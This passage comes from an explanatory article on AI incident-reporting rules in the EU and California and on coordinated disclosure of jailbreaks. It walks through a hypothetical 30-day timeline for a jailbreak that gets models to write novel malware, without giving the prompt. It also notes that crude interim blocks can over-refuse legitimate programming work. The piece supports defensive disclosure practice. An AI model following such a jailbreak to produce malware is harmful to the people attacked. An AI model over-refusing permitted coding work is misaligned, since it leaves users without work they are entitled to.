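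The EU's test is broader. A serious incident is one that leads "directly or indirectly" to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. That wording doesn't exclude harm that a user causes on purpose. Under the code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, a first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm. If a hospital had to close because of an attack that a model helped to build, the developer might have to report it in the EU but not in California. Two fraudulent invoice payments would probably be too small to count in either place.

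A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, is closer to software disclosure. Since September 2026 it has required makers of digital products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and send fuller details within 72 hours. It could cover a model built into a product sold in Europe. It is less certain whether a jailbreak counts as a "vulnerability" under the law, and many purely online services fall outside it.

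Under these laws, governments learn about harm after it has happened. Developers still have to arrange early warnings among themselves, and most misuse will never meet the legal criteria for reporting.

### A timeline for one jailbreak

Suppose an outside researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a developer's newest model to write malware that no other public tool can produce. It also works on two rivals' models, though less reliably. The researcher has seen no sign that attackers know about it. No law sets a timetable for disclosure in this case, but current practice for disclosing software vulnerabilities suggests one.

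| Day | Step | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher sends a private report with the prompt, the model version and the number of attempts it took. Both sides agree to publish on day 30. | The developer learns everything |
| 1 | The developer reproduces the jailbreak, searches stored conversations for earlier uses and puts an interim block in place. | Nobody new |
| 2 | The developer sends the method to the two rivals and alerts government testers to the risk. | Rivals get the prompt; officials get a description and the severity |
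| 7 | The developer announces that it has received a report, naming the model and the publication date. | The public learns that a jailbreak exists |
| 8 to 29 | Staff build new tests and a more lasting fix, and the researcher tries to break it. | Outside testers may see the new cases |
| 30 | The developer and the researcher publish the class of technique, the affected models and the test results. | The public learns how the attack works in general |

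The interim block will probably be crude and may refuse a lot of legitimate programming work, as Anthropic's new classifier did, so the developer should set a date for reviewing it. Without a review date, a block meant to last one week can easily become permanent.

The search on day 1 can change the schedule. If it finds that criminals have used the jailbreak, the developer should warn the public within a week, even if the fix is incomplete. Finding nothing is only mildly reassuring, because attackers may have used the jailbreak on a rival's model or in conversations the developer has since deleted.

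On day 30 the developer can report, for example, that it now blocks the original prompt every time, blocks 90% of the unseen variants, and refuses 1% more of the harmless look-alikes. Customers would learn much more from this than from an announcement that the problem is fixed.

One of the rivals may not be ready by day 30. The researcher could give it another two weeks if it explains the delay, much as CERT/CC allows more time for difficult changes. A rival that never replied should get no extension, since waiting would leave its customers unknowingly exposed. In either case, the researcher should keep the exact prompt private until other public tools can produce the same malware, which may take much longer than 30 days.
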